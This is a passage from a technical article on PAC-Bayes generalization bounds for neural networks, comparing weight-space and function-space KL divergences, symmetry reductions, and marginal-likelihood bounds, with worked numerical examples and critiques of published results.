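| 500 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.224 |
| 50,000 | 0.707 |
| 100,000 | 1.000 |

A bound of 1 or more is vacuous, since no error rate exceeds 1. The bound reaches 1 when the divergence is about two nats per example. The earlier million-weight network, with a divergence of 0.725 nats per weight, has a bound of 2.7.

Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, use a sharper version. Its left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with the training error as its probability of heads and one with the true error:

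KL(training error‖true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / n

With 5,000 nats and a training error of 2%, this version limits the true error to 15%, compared with 24% for McAllester's.

### Why the bound holds for functions

KL(Q‖P) appears in one step of the proof, the change of measure. This step turns a statement about P, which is easy to prove because P is fixed in advance, into a statement about Q.

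1. For any numerical property h of a predictor, E_Q[h] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[eʰ]. To see this, move the divergence to the left. The left side is then the average under Q of log(eʰ dP/dQ), and by Jensen's inequality it is at most the logarithm of the average, which is at most log E_P[eʰ].
2. Let h be t times the gap between a predictor's true and training error, for some fixed t > 0. For one predictor chosen before the data, Hoeffding's lemma limits the average of eʰ over all possible training sets to exp(t²/8n).
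3. Since P doesn't depend on the data, the same limit applies to the average of E_P[eʰ] over training sets. By Markov's inequality, E_P[eʰ] exceeds exp(t²/8n)/δ with probability at most δ.
4. Substituting this into the first step and dividing by t gives

true error − training error ≤ t/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/t

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*. (They print t² instead of t in the first term, apparently by mistake. For t above 1, this only makes the bound looser.) The user has to choose t before seeing the data. McAllester's form avoids this choice by adding the term log n + 2.

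None of these steps involves weights. A predictor only needs a true error and a training error, and a function has both. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, proves the change of measure directly for distributions over functions. It also covers the case where training returns a single function f, which makes the divergence −log P(f). For a function with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this is about 69 nats. If P gives each individual function probability zero, as a GP does, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

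If a prior on weights is fixed before seeing the data, so is its pushforward. Honavar and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to the pushforwards of the prior and posterior. The errors don't change, because they depend on the weights only through the function, but the divergence can be smaller. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already argued that bounds with a prior on functions can be tighter for this reason.

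### Why an underestimate gives no guarantee

By the data processing inequality, the divergence between weights is at least the divergence between functions, so the generalization bound remains valid with the divergence between weights in it. This divergence also has a closed form for Gaussians, but the resulting bound may be very loose. The divergence between functions would give a tighter bound, but nobody can compute it for a real network. The divergence at a finite set of measurement points is often easy to compute, but it can be smaller than the divergence between functions, so the bound may not hold if one uses it.

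Suppose a learner memorizes its training data. Its prior labels every possible image yes or no by an independent fair coin flip. After training on 50,000 different images, the posterior Q gives those images their observed labels and still labels all others by coin flip. The training error is zero, and the error on new images is 50%. The prior gives the training labels probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the divergence is 50,000 × log 2 ≈ 34,657 nats.

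| Where one measures the divergence | KL, in nats | Resulting "bound" | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | 34,657 | 0.589 | 0.5 |
| 500 of the training images | 347 | 0.060 | 0.5 |
| 500 other images | 0 | 0.013 | 0.5 |

Only the first row is a bound.

Here, as with exact GP posteriors, the divergence measured at the training inputs equals the full function-space divergence, because Q and the prior have the same conditional distribution over the rest of the function given its values at those inputs. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) uses this property to construct PAC-Bayes bounds. A trained network generally lacks this property because its weights determine its values everywhere.

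Cheng and colleagues use the same idea with a quantity that is easier to compute, the squared size of the network's centred outputs at reference inputs. This is proportional to the divergence at those inputs if both distributions are Gaussian with the same spherical covariance and the prior's mean is zero. They call it a proxy and not an exact evaluation, and it is good enough for comparing networks but not for a guarantee.

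#### The Dirichlet-process bound

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports much better results than these difficulties would lead one to expect. It places the prior on the distribution that generates the data, using a Dirichlet process, which is a distribution over probability distributions. A learning algorithm maps each data distribution to a set of weights. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between the resulting prior and posterior over weights is at most the divergence between the prior and posterior Dirichlet processes, however many weights the network has.

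This step is correct, but Vashishtha then divides the space of examples into 256 cells and incorrectly puts the divergence between the cells' probabilities into the bound. Reducing a distribution to its cell probabilities is itself a map, so this divergence is only a lower bound on the divergence between the Dirichlet processes. It may well be lower than the divergence between the weights too.

On the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the method adds 8.7 percentage points to the training error of every network, so the bound for a convolutional network with 4.2 million weights is 8.8%. But the theorem allows any division into cells, including a single cell, which would make the divergence zero and reduce the added amount to 0.9 points. The "bound" would then be 0.9% for a learner that memorized random labels and 2.4% for a two-layer network whose measured test error is 2.6%.

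Once the cells separate all the training examples, each doubling of the number of cells adds about 41,600 nats to the computed divergence. The full divergence between the two processes is therefore infinite when the base distribution is continuous, as the uniform one in these experiments is. Vashishtha does note that only the supremum over all divisions into cells gives the exact divergence. The reported percentages are above the measured test errors, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

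### Replacing the KL divergence

The regularized KL divergence of Cinquin and Bamler stays finite between a network and a GP, but it cannot simply replace KL(Q‖P) in a bound with a GP prior. The change-of-measure inequality has to hold for whatever h the data produce, and the KL divergence is the smallest number for which it holds for every h. The regularized version is never larger than the KL divergence and is sometimes finite where the KL divergence is infinite, so in those cases the inequality fails for some h.

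At M inputs, adding γM to the diagonals of both covariance matrices has the same effect as adding independent noise of variance γM to every function value. The regularized divergence is therefore the ordinary KL divergence between the distributions of the noisy function values. It can support a bound on the error of the noisy functions, but not on that of the original functions.

For example, suppose the memorizing learner's prior gives each image an independent N(0, 1) value whose sign is the predicted class, and Q sets the value at each training image to exactly +1 or −1, matching its label. The KL divergence is infinite. Adding noise of variance 1 to both the prior and Q reduces it to ½ log 2 = 0.347 nats per training image, or 17,329 in total, which adds 0.42 to the training error in the bound. The noiseless functions have zero training error, which would give a bound of 0.42, but their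 true error is 0.5, so this bound is false. The noisy functions misclassify 16% of the training images, and using their training error gives a correct bound of 0.58.

With very little noise, the two kinds of function would make almost the same predictions, but the divergence would be large. In this example, a noise variance of 10⁻¹⁰ gives 11.5 nats per training image, far above the two nats per image at which the bound becomes vacuous. Adding more measurement points does not remove the dependence on them either, because with γ fixed, the noise variance γM grows without limit.

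A Wasserstein version needs a different proof. It starts from the inequality

E_Q[h] − E_P[h] ≤ κ W₁(Q, P)

where W₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance and κ is a limit on how steeply h can change. Here h is the gap between true and training error. Rouchouse and colleagues point out that this gap must therefore change gradually with whatever represents the predictor. The error rate of a classifier doesn't, since it jumps when a prediction crosses the decision boundary, so one needs a smoother loss.

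If we represent the predictor by its weights, the classic upper bound on κ is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. For example, eight layers with a factor of 2 each give a bound of 256. If we represent the predictor as a function, κ is at most twice the slope of the loss, but only if we measure the distance between two functions by their largest difference at any input. The average squared difference that Wild and colleagues use in training is too weak, because two functions can agree closely on average and still differ at every training input.

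The distance also isn't divided by n, so more data do not tighten the bound unless one can show that κ shrinks as n grows. This seems to me the more serious obstacle to using the bound with a GP prior, though it makes the bound loose rather than invalid.

### What the divergence between weights wastes

Rouchouse and colleagues illustrate the looseness of weight-space bounds with a network that has one hidden ReLU unit:

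f(x) = w₂ · max(w₁x, 0)

Let the prior be N(0, 1) on each weight. For some λ > 0, let Q make the weights independent Gaussians with means λ and 1/λ and standard deviations also λ and 1/λ. Because of the scaling symmetry of ReLU units, every λ gives the same distribution over functions. In the Gaussian formula the logarithms of the two weights cancel, which leaves

KL(Q‖P) = λ² + 1/λ² − 1

This is 1 nat at λ = 1 and 99 nats at λ = 10. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 0.08 to the training error in the first case and 0.24 in the second, even though the predictions are identical.

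The divergence between weight distributions exceeds the divergence between functions by the last term of the formula given earlier, which is the average divergence between Q and the prior within sets of weights that compute the same function. Honavar and colleagues prove this for any map from weights to predictions, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces* (Aladrah and Anselmi, 2026) proves it for weights related by a symmetry.

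In a small example with four weight settings, settings 1 and 2 compute function A, and settings 3 and 4 compute function B. The prior gives each setting probability ¼, and Q gives them probabilities 0.9, 0, 0.05 and 0.05. The divergence between the distributions over weights is 0.992 nats, and between the distributions over functions it is 0.368 nats. The difference, 0.624, is 0.9 × log 2, because Q puts all of its probability for A on setting 1, while the prior splits it evenly between settings 1 and 2.

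If Q instead gave settings 1 and 2 probability 0.45 each, its predictions would be the same and its divergence between weights would be 0.368. Honavar and colleagues show that, in general, the smallest divergence from the prior among all distributions over weights that give the same distribution over functions equals the divergence between functions. A distribution reaches this minimum by dividing each function's probability among its weight settings in the same proportions as the prior. They stress that the function-space bound is therefore the ordinary bound with a better choice of Q, not a new inequality.

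Beck and Ochs use the same formula for symmetries of the data, such as translations of an image. They replace each function with its average over transformed inputs. Averaging cannot increase the divergence, but unlike exchanging equivalent weights, it changes the predictions.

#### Permutations and sign flips

Honavar and colleagues show that the excess is at most log m when the prior divides its probability equally among a finite set of m equivalent settings. For the earlier layer of 100 tanh units, removing permutations and sign flips therefore reduces the divergence by at most 433 nats, or 0.009 nats per example with 50,000 training examples. If the divergence was 5,000 nats, a reduction of 433 nats lowers the bound from 0.224 to 0.214 above the training error. The reduction matters only if the divergence was already small. If it was 500 nats, the bound falls from 0.072 to 0.029 above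 the training error.

This changes little in larger networks. A layer of 1,000 tanh units saves up to 6,605 nats, but there are a million weights between two such layers, so the saving is less than 0.01 nats per weight. In the earlier one-weight example, the posterior's KL divergence from the prior was 0.725 nats.

Under rescaling, however, the equivalent weights form a continuous curve, and the excess can be arbitrarily large, as the ReLU example shows.

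### Removing the effect of rescaling

Rouchouse and colleagues look for a representation between weights and functions, which they call a lift. It must be the same for all rescaled versions of a network and still determine the function. Their lift lists the product of the weights along every path from an input to an output, together with the sign of every weight. For the network with one hidden unit, the weights (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) both give the product 1 and two plus signs.

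The proof of the PAC-Bayes bound works for the lifted distributions too. Repeated use of the data processing inequality then gives a chain:

KL between functions ≤ KL between lifted distributions ≤ smallest KL over random rescalings ≤ smallest KL over fixed rescalings ≤ KL between weights

A fixed rescaling uses one factor per hidden unit, while a random rescaling can use different factors for different draws of the weights. Every quantity in the chain gives a valid bound.

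The lifted divergence has no closed form, even when all the weights are independent Gaussians. A product of Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, and even with two factors its density involves a Bessel function. Different paths also share weights, so their products are dependent and the divergence doesn't split into a sum over paths. There are also far more paths than weights. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs has 89,400 weights, not counting biases, and 78.4 million paths. The divergence is no easier to compute with random rescalings, since the rescaled weights have no simple distribution.

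Optimizing over fixed rescalings is tractable. If the prior is a zero-mean Gaussian with the same variance for every weight, the divergence is a strictly convex function of the logarithms of the factors, so it has a single minimum. The algorithm goes through the hidden units in turn, using a formula to set each factor to its best value given the others. It repeats this until the factors settle, and Rouchouse and colleagues prove that they converge to the minimum.

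At that minimum, the sum of the mean squares of each unit's incoming weights, minus the same sum for its outgoing weights, is the same under Q as under the prior. In the one-unit example, this difference is zero under the prior, so the algorithm makes the mean squares of the two weights equal, which reduces the divergence from 99 nats to 1 in a single step.

The factors depend on the trained network, but the prior P can still be fixed in advance, as the bound requires. One can apply the factors to Q alone, and the bound holds for every Q.

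#### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Rouchouse and colleagues centred Q on the trained weights and computed bounds for fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks had 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and 55,000 training images, and the CIFAR-10 network had about 5.2 million weights and 50,000 training images. Rescaling typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter of its value, which halved the bound and made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. The bounds were still far from the true errors. The MNIST networks had test accuracies between 95.8% and 98.1%.

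It is less clear how much of this gain comes from symmetry. On MNIST the prior was N(0, 1) for every weight, and Q had a standard deviation of 0.03. If every weight has a mean square of 0.002 under Q, the divergence for a hidden unit with 784 incoming and ten outgoing weights is 2,388 nats. The best rescaling reduces this to 374 nats, in effect by narrowing the prior on the incoming weights from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.045.

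That is close to the usual choice of one over the square root of the number of inputs, which is 0.036. With this prior and a hidden layer of 100 units, the divergence would be 367 nats without any rescaling. So in this example the algorithm mostly corrects for a badly scaled prior. On CIFAR-10 the researchers varied the prior's standard deviation from 0.01 to 1, but they used the same value for all layers. A comparison with priors scaled layer by layer would show what rescaling itself contributes.

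Other methods reduce the divergence without addressing the symmetries. Schnaus and colleagues take the prior from an earlier task, which is allowed because the prior doesn't depend on the new training data. They then choose each layer's covariance scale by minimizing an approximate PAC-Bayes bound, and obtain non-vacuous bounds.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, reduce the number of random weights by writing each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices of rank r and putting the distributions on those. For a recurrent network that forecasts air pollution in Beijing, the bound was non-vacuous below a rank of about 11, but always vacuous for the full-rank network. The network they recommend in practice, whose forecasts they report, used ranks of 14 and 20, which are above that threshold.

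### Choosing a prior once the symmetry is gone

Aladrah and Anselmi treat each set of weights related by a symmetry as a single point, which gives a space called a quotient. As with the lift, the errors stay the same and the divergence cannot increase. But one still has to choose a prior on the quotient, and most of their paper is about that choice.

Their main experiment is a regression with 64 cosine waves, in which only three of the true coefficients are nonzero. The model writes each coefficient as a product, w = ac, so multiplying a and dividing c by the same number leaves w unchanged. They trained the model on 32 examples by SGD and fitted a spherical Gaussian Q to 51 snapshots of w from late in training. For the bound, they used a separate sample of 20,000 examples and a squared error divided by 4 and capped at 1.

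They compared two priors on w. The neutral prior is a Gaussian with standard deviation 20. The other, which they call an implicit-bias prior, multiplies this density by 1/√|w| for each coefficient (with 0.001 added to |w| to keep the factor finite), which puts more weight on coefficients near zero. They derive the factor from the geometry of the pairs (a, c) that have the same product. In their analysis, this geometry also biases SGD towards small coefficients without any explicit penalty.

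| Model and prior | Training error of Q on the separate sample | KL, in nats | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine regression, neutral | 0.005 | 586 | 0.128 |
| Cosine regression, implicit-bias | 0.005 | 347 | 0.100 |
| Attention, neutral | 0.061 | 2,288 | 0.301 |
| Attention, implicit-bias | 0.061 | 2,263 | 0.300 |

McAllester's formula reproduces these figures. For the first row, with n = 20,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 585.6 + 3.0 + 9.9 + 2 = 600.5. Dividing by 39,999 and taking the square root gives 0.1225, and adding the error of 0.0053 gives 0.128.

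In the attention model, a small version of the layer used in transformers, the implicit-bias prior hardly helped. Its correction acts along only eight symmetry directions, while the divergence covers 384 parameters. When the neutral prior's standard deviation was 0.75 or less, the implicit-bias prior slightly increased the divergence.

Neither comparison tests the removal of symmetry. In the regression, both priors are distributions over w, defined after the redundant pairs have been merged. Aladrah and Anselmi do not report the divergence over a and c, and they say that the experiments evaluate the choice of prior, not the quotient.

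The size of the improvement also depends on the width of the neutral prior. A standard deviation of 20 is very wide when the largest true coefficient is 1.2. The reported divergence implies that Q has a variance of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per coefficient. If Q's mean is close to the true coefficients, a plain Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.25 would have a divergence of about 327 nats, which is below the 347 in the table. The implicit-bias prior would still lower the divergence by 108 nats at that width, so its effect is real, but narrowing the Gaussian would have given most of the improvement in the bound.

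They could also have bounded the error without the divergence. Q was fitted before anyone looked at the 20,000 extra examples, so these work as an ordinary test set. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound of 0.014 on the true error, about a seventh of the better PAC-Bayes bound, with the same 95% confidence.

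## Bounds computed from the marginal likelihood

Let P be any prior over classifiers, and let Q be P conditioned on the classifier fitting every training label. The KL divergence between these distributions over functions, KL(Q‖P), is exactly minus the logarithm of the probability that a classifier drawn from P does so. One could sample from Q by drawing classifiers from P until one fits every label.

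Let P(Y) be the prior probability of drawing a function that fits all the training labels Y. Among those functions, Q keeps the relative probabilities of P, and it gives all other functions probability zero. The density ratio of Q to P is therefore 1/P(Y) for every function that Q can produce, which gives

KL(Q‖P) = −log P(Y)

If the likelihood is 1 for a function that fits all the labels and 0 otherwise, P(Y) is the marginal likelihood and Q is the exact Bayesian posterior. The identity behind the ELBO gives the same result, since the expected log-likelihood under Q is zero.

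Restricting a prior on weights to the settings that fit the labels gives the same divergence, because those settings also have prior probability P(Y). The choice of Q therefore explains why the divergence is smaller than in the usual weight-space bounds. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, point out that this Q covers all the weights with zero training error, including the reordered copies of each solution and connected solutions that a Gaussian around one trained network can't reach.

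### Labels instead of function values

As shown earlier, a GP posterior has an infinite divergence from its prior if the observations have no noise. But a class label only fixes the sign of the function at the labelled input. If f(1) has prior N(0, 1), it is positive with probability ½, so after observing a positive label, the posterior's divergence from the prior is log 2, or 0.693 nats.

When a second input is added whose function value has correlation 0.607 with that of the first, the GP assigns probability 0.354 to two positive labels and 0.146 to a positive label followed by a negative one. The corresponding divergences are 1.04 and 1.92 nats. The first pair has the smaller divergence because nearby inputs are more likely to belong to the same class under the prior.

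Comparing labels instead of function values can also make the divergence between a network and a GP finite. The functions f(x) = wx have an infinite divergence from this GP at the inputs 1 and 2. But if w has a symmetric distribution, the two labels are both positive or both negative, each with probability ½. The GP gives each of these pairs probability 0.354, so the divergence between the labels is log(0.5/0.354) = 0.346 nats. More generally, N inputs have only 2ᴺ possible labellings, and a non-degenerate GP gives each of them positive probability, so every distribution over labellings has a finite divergence from the GP's.

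This reduction keeps everything that determines a classifier's error rate, provided the finite set contains every possible input. Bernstein (2023), in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, notes that computer programs always have a finite input space. For example, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ greyscale images with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels. The divergence between a network and a GP over all of these images is finite but may be enormous. The divergence for the restricted prior is still −log P(Y).

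### From the probability to a bound

Since every function in Q has zero training error, the KL divergence between the two biased coins in the sharper PAC-Bayes bound reduces to −log(1 − true error). Bernstein uses a version of that bound which gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error ≤ 1 − exp( −[−log P(Y) + log(2n/δ)] / (n − 1) )

With 10,000 training examples, −log P(Y) = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the second logarithm is 12.9. The exponent is then −1,012.9/9,999 = −0.1013, so the average error is at most about 9.6%. McAllester's form would give a bound of 22.5%.

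A divergence of 1,000 nats means that the prior gave the training labels a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Over 10,000 labels, that is about 90.5% per label, which is why the bound is close to 9.5%. The memorizing learner from the previous section had 50,000 training examples, and its prior gave each label a probability of 50%. Its bound is now 50.02%, almost equal to its true error of 50%.

This formula limits the average error of draws from Q. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove a version for a single draw, following an argument that McAllester published in 1998. The same example shows why it works:

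1. A function with a true error of 10% fits 10,000 random examples with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁻¹⁰⁵⁴.
2. Consider all functions with an error of at least 10% that nevertheless fit the training set. Averaged over training sets, their total prior probability is at most e⁻¹⁰⁵⁴. By Markov's inequality, it is at most 20 times that for 95% of training sets.
3. All the functions that fit have a total prior probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The bad ones therefore make up at most about 10⁻²² of Q.

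For functions with 9% error, the first step gives e⁻⁹⁴³, which is larger than e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the argument no longer excludes them. The full theorem has to work for every error level at once, because P(Y) is unknown until the data arrive. This adds a term log n. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, a function drawn from Q satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − γ:

−log(1 − true error) < [−log P(Y) + log n + log(1/δ) + log(1/γ)] / (n − 1)

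With γ = 0.01, the limit in the example is 9.7%, so covering 99% of individual draws costs very little.

### Computing the probability of the labels

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁴³⁴ by drawing random networks and counting those that fit is hopeless. Valle-Pérez and Louis approximate it in three steps:

1. Replace the network by the GP it converges to at infinite width.
2. Estimate the kernel at the training inputs. For each pair of images, multiply the activations in the last hidden layer, average over units and over random networks, then scale by the weight variance and add the bias variance. The number of random networks is a tenth of the number of training examples.
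3. Approximate the probability that the GP has the right sign at every training input. This is an integral over n dimensions with no closed form. They use expectation propagation, which replaces each sign constraint with a Gaussian factor and refines the factors one at a time.

The last step takes on the order of n³ operations, and they put the practical limit at about 100,000 examples.

The theorem is rigorous for exact sampling from Q, but the first step replaces the finite network with a GP, so the theorem applies to the GP rather than the network. It still applies when the kernel is estimated, because the random networks don't depend on the training data and the GP with the estimated kernel is therefore a valid prior. The third step breaks the guarantee, because expectation propagation comes with no bound on its error. If −log P(Y) is 1,100 and the approximation returns 1,000, the reported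 bound is 9.6% when it should be 10.5%.

Bernstein avoids the third step by changing Q. At the training inputs, he replaces the restricted GP with independent Gaussians restricted to the same signs. With labels y of ±1 and kernel matrix K, the divergence from the prior is

n(log 2 − ½) + (det K)^(1/n) [ (½ − 1/π) tr K⁻¹ + (1/π) yᵀK⁻¹y ]

This is never less than −log P(Y), so it also gives a valid bound for the original Q. In the example with two inputs, it is 1.16 nats for equal labels and 2.13 for different ones, close to the exact values of 1.04 and 1.92. It can be very loose if the eigenvalues of K differ widely. If half of them are 1 and half are 0.0001, the formula gives more than 9 nats per label, while assigning each label probability 1/2 gives only 0.693.

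### The 2020 experiments

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* applied a bound to neural networks in 2018, and Valle-Pérez and Louis later extended it. They ran more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures, from fully connected networks to large convolutional ones such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The five image datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST, KMNIST, EMNIST (handwritten characters) and CIFAR-10. They merged the classes of each dataset into two groups and trained the networks, mostly with Adam, a variant of SGD, until the training error was zero.

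They judged the bound by seven criteria, which they had also applied to earlier bounds:

| A good bound should | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the difficulty of the data | Met | Rises with corrupted labels and usually ranks the datasets correctly |
| Follow the size of the training set | Met | Falls at about the same rate as the test error |
| Follow changes of architecture | Met | Correlates with test error on all five datasets |
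| Follow changes of optimizer | Not met | Has the same value for every optimizer |
| Be close to the true error | Met | Always below 100%, and often fairly tight |
| Be quick to compute | Open | Number of operations grows as n³ |
| Be rigorous | Open | Holds for exact Bayesian sampling, not for the approximations or for SGD |

For the first criterion, they randomized a growing share of the labels in training sets of 10,000 images. The bound rose with the test error for both a convolutional and a fully connected network, and it kept CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and MNIST in the right order.

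The architecture results are weaker evidence. In a test on 1,000 KMNIST images, the bound correctly ranked average pooling ahead of max pooling, and both ahead of no pooling. (Pooling merges neighbouring positions in an image.) It also tracked the effect of depth in a convolutional network on MNIST. But the large modern architectures differed so little in test error that Valle-Pérez and Louis couldn't tell whether the remaining disagreements came from the theory or from the approximations.

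#### Why the bound follows the learning curve

The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities of each label given the earlier ones. If the model gives the wrong label a small probability p, the correct label adds −log(1 − p), or about p nats, to the negative log marginal likelihood. Dividing the total by n therefore gives roughly the error averaged over all training-set sizes up to n. The bound is then close to the average of the learning curve rather than its value at n, which is the true error.

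If the error falls in proportion to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the average falls at the same rate but is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − α). This factor is about 1.43 for α = 0.3 and 2 for α = 0.5. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove this for large n, under a condition on how much p varies. Without that condition, the factor may be a different constant.

The measured rates clustered by dataset, and the bound reproduced the differences between datasets. The bound's rates were somewhat inaccurate, which the paper attributes to expectation propagation.

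### Comparison with measures of trained networks

Most competing measures use the weights after training. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether such measures stay stable when a change in training hardly affects the test error. One was the path norm, which combines the products of weights along all paths through the network. They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images. With SGD and momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and fluctuated. With Adam's learning rate reduced by a factor of ten, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude.

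Changing the learning rate by a factor of ten also reversed the path norm's response to corrupted labels. The marginal-likelihood bound rose smoothly as more labels were corrupted. The bound is calculated without the trained network, so changing the optimizer cannot affect it, and its stability under such changes is not evidence in its favour.

The comparison across datasets is more informative. A standard PAC-Bayes measure, based on Gaussians around the trained weights and around the origin, was much less sensitive to training settings than the path norm. But it gave almost identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, whose test errors differed clearly. The marginal-likelihood bound put the three datasets in the right order and reproduced the different slopes of their learning curves. However, Zhang and Louis computed the bound on two-class versions of the datasets, which weakens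 the comparison.

They also examined recent PAC-Bayes bounds based on compressing the network, which are among the tightest known. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the KL term in these bounds hardly changed with the size of the training set. The bounds followed the test error mainly because the compressed network's training error followed it too.

### Gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

The bound covers functions drawn from Q, but nobody trains a network by drawing random weights until one setting fits. Suppose gradient descent always reaches zero training error and returns functions with distribution R. Then

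KL(R‖P) = −log P(Y) + KL(R‖Q)

Adding the second term makes the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound apply to R. In the example with 1,000 nats, a further 500 nats would raise the bound from 9.6% to 14.0%. R therefore does not have to match Q closely, but the published bounds omit this term.

The evidence on how close the two distributions are comes mainly from comparing the probabilities of individual functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* compared how often two variants of SGD found particular Boolean functions with the probabilities of those functions under a GP. The two were similar, though the paper discusses signs that SGD sometimes departs from Bayesian sampling. Mingard (2020) made the comparison for a range of architectures and datasets in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. The Bayesian posterior largely determined which functions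 SGD found, and settings such as the batch size and learning rate made smaller differences. These comparisons also estimate the Bayesian probabilities with GPs, so they share some of the bound's approximations.

Theory gives only conditional support for treating SGD as sampling from the posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate settles into a stationary distribution around an optimum. How close this distribution is to the posterior depends on the tuning. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) considers Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to each gradient step. At temperature 1 this samples from the posterior, so it reaches each minimum with probability proportional to that minimum's marginal likelihood. Ordinary SGD doesn't have this exact property.

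A more direct test is to change the prior and see whether the functions SGD finds change too. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this for functions that map seven bits to one in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 labels. They trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. Increasing the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8 weakened the prior's bias towards simple functions.

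For simple target functions, the networks with larger initial weights generalized much worse, even though SGD fitted the training labels in both cases. Their prior still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this was not enough because the number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Multiplying the prior by an approximate likelihood predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions SGD found.

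This is good evidence that the prior matters for networks trained by SGD, but it is an imperfect test of the Bayesian account because larger initial weights also change where SGD starts and how it moves.

Gradient descent may also do better than a typical draw from Q. Bernstein argues that a very wide network behaves like the average of many draws if it is trained to a large normalized margin, meaning that it classifies the training data confidently relative to the size of its weights. Averaging removes the random errors of individual functions, so a bound on the error of a typical draw would be looser than necessary for the trained network.

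#### Width and optimizer

The GP limit does not depend on layer width, so the computed bound is the same for a layer of 100 units as for one of 10,000. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that their theorem could capture the effect of width if someone could compute P(Y) for the finite network. The optimizer's effect is harder to capture because the theorem has no term for it.

Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that the bound may only measure how well the corresponding GP performs. A GP's kernel stays fixed, while a finite network can learn new features from the data. They accept this limit and describe the bound as a calibration tool. If a measure of the trained weights still tracks the error on some problem where the bound no longer does, they would count that as evidence for the weight-based measure.

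Mingard and colleagues, like Valle-Pérez and Louis, separate the question of why networks with far more weights than data generalize at all from that of how to improve a network that already works. The bound helps answer the first question, since the prior strongly limits which functions are likely, but it cannot help an engineer choose between SGD and Adam for a fixed architecture.

### Whether a higher marginal likelihood means a better model

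In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue that the marginal likelihood is the wrong measure for choosing a trained model. It measures how probable the data were under the prior, while the user wants to know how well the posterior will predict new data.

Their clearest example uses sums of sines and cosines. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum with nine frequencies, and compared a model with nine frequencies to one with three, using an N(0, 1) prior on every coefficient. The larger model fitted the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was only 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the smaller model.

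This happened because the larger model predicted the first few points badly. The N(0, 1) prior gives the fast waves the same expected strength as the slow ones, but in the true function they were much weaker. The larger model began to predict better than the smaller one after about 50 points, but the marginal likelihood also includes the early errors, so it remained higher for the smaller model until there were 297 points. With a prior that gave the fast waves less strength, the larger model did well throughout.

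*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) replies that a high marginal likelihood does guarantee good performance on new data, through PAC-Bayes theorems, and calls the debate "far from concluded". Both sides can be right, because bounds can hold without ranking models correctly. Suppose two classifiers are trained on 10,000 examples. The first has a divergence of 1,000 nats and a true error of 5%, and the second has a divergence of 1,400 nats and a true error of 2%. Their error bounds are 9.6% and 13.2%. Both bounds hold, but the classifier with the lower bound has the higher true error.

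Lotfi and colleagues also compared 25 convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a narrow prior on the weights, the marginal likelihood was positively correlated with test accuracy. With wider priors the correlation became negative, although the accuracies hardly changed. This result is less relevant to the bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis because they used a different estimate of the marginal likelihood from Lotfi and colleagues, whose Laplace approximation covers only one peak of the posterior and penalizes the number of weights. The width of the prior also often has no effect on P(Y). In a ReLU network without biases, changing the width only rescales the output, which leaves the sign and therefore the label unchanged.

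The marginal likelihood can also overfit. Lotfi and colleagues used a neural network as the mean function of a GP and trained it to maximize the marginal likelihood. The prior then concentrated around the training data, and the model made poor, overconfident predictions elsewhere. A PAC-Bayes bound with this prior would be invalid, because the prior depends on the data. Choosing among a few priors fixed in advance keeps the bound valid and loosens it only slightly. Making it hold for 19 architectures at once requires dividing δ by 19, which adds 2.9 nats.

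Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the later data points. It was higher for the larger model in the example with waves, and it correlated positively with test accuracy for both narrow and wide priors.

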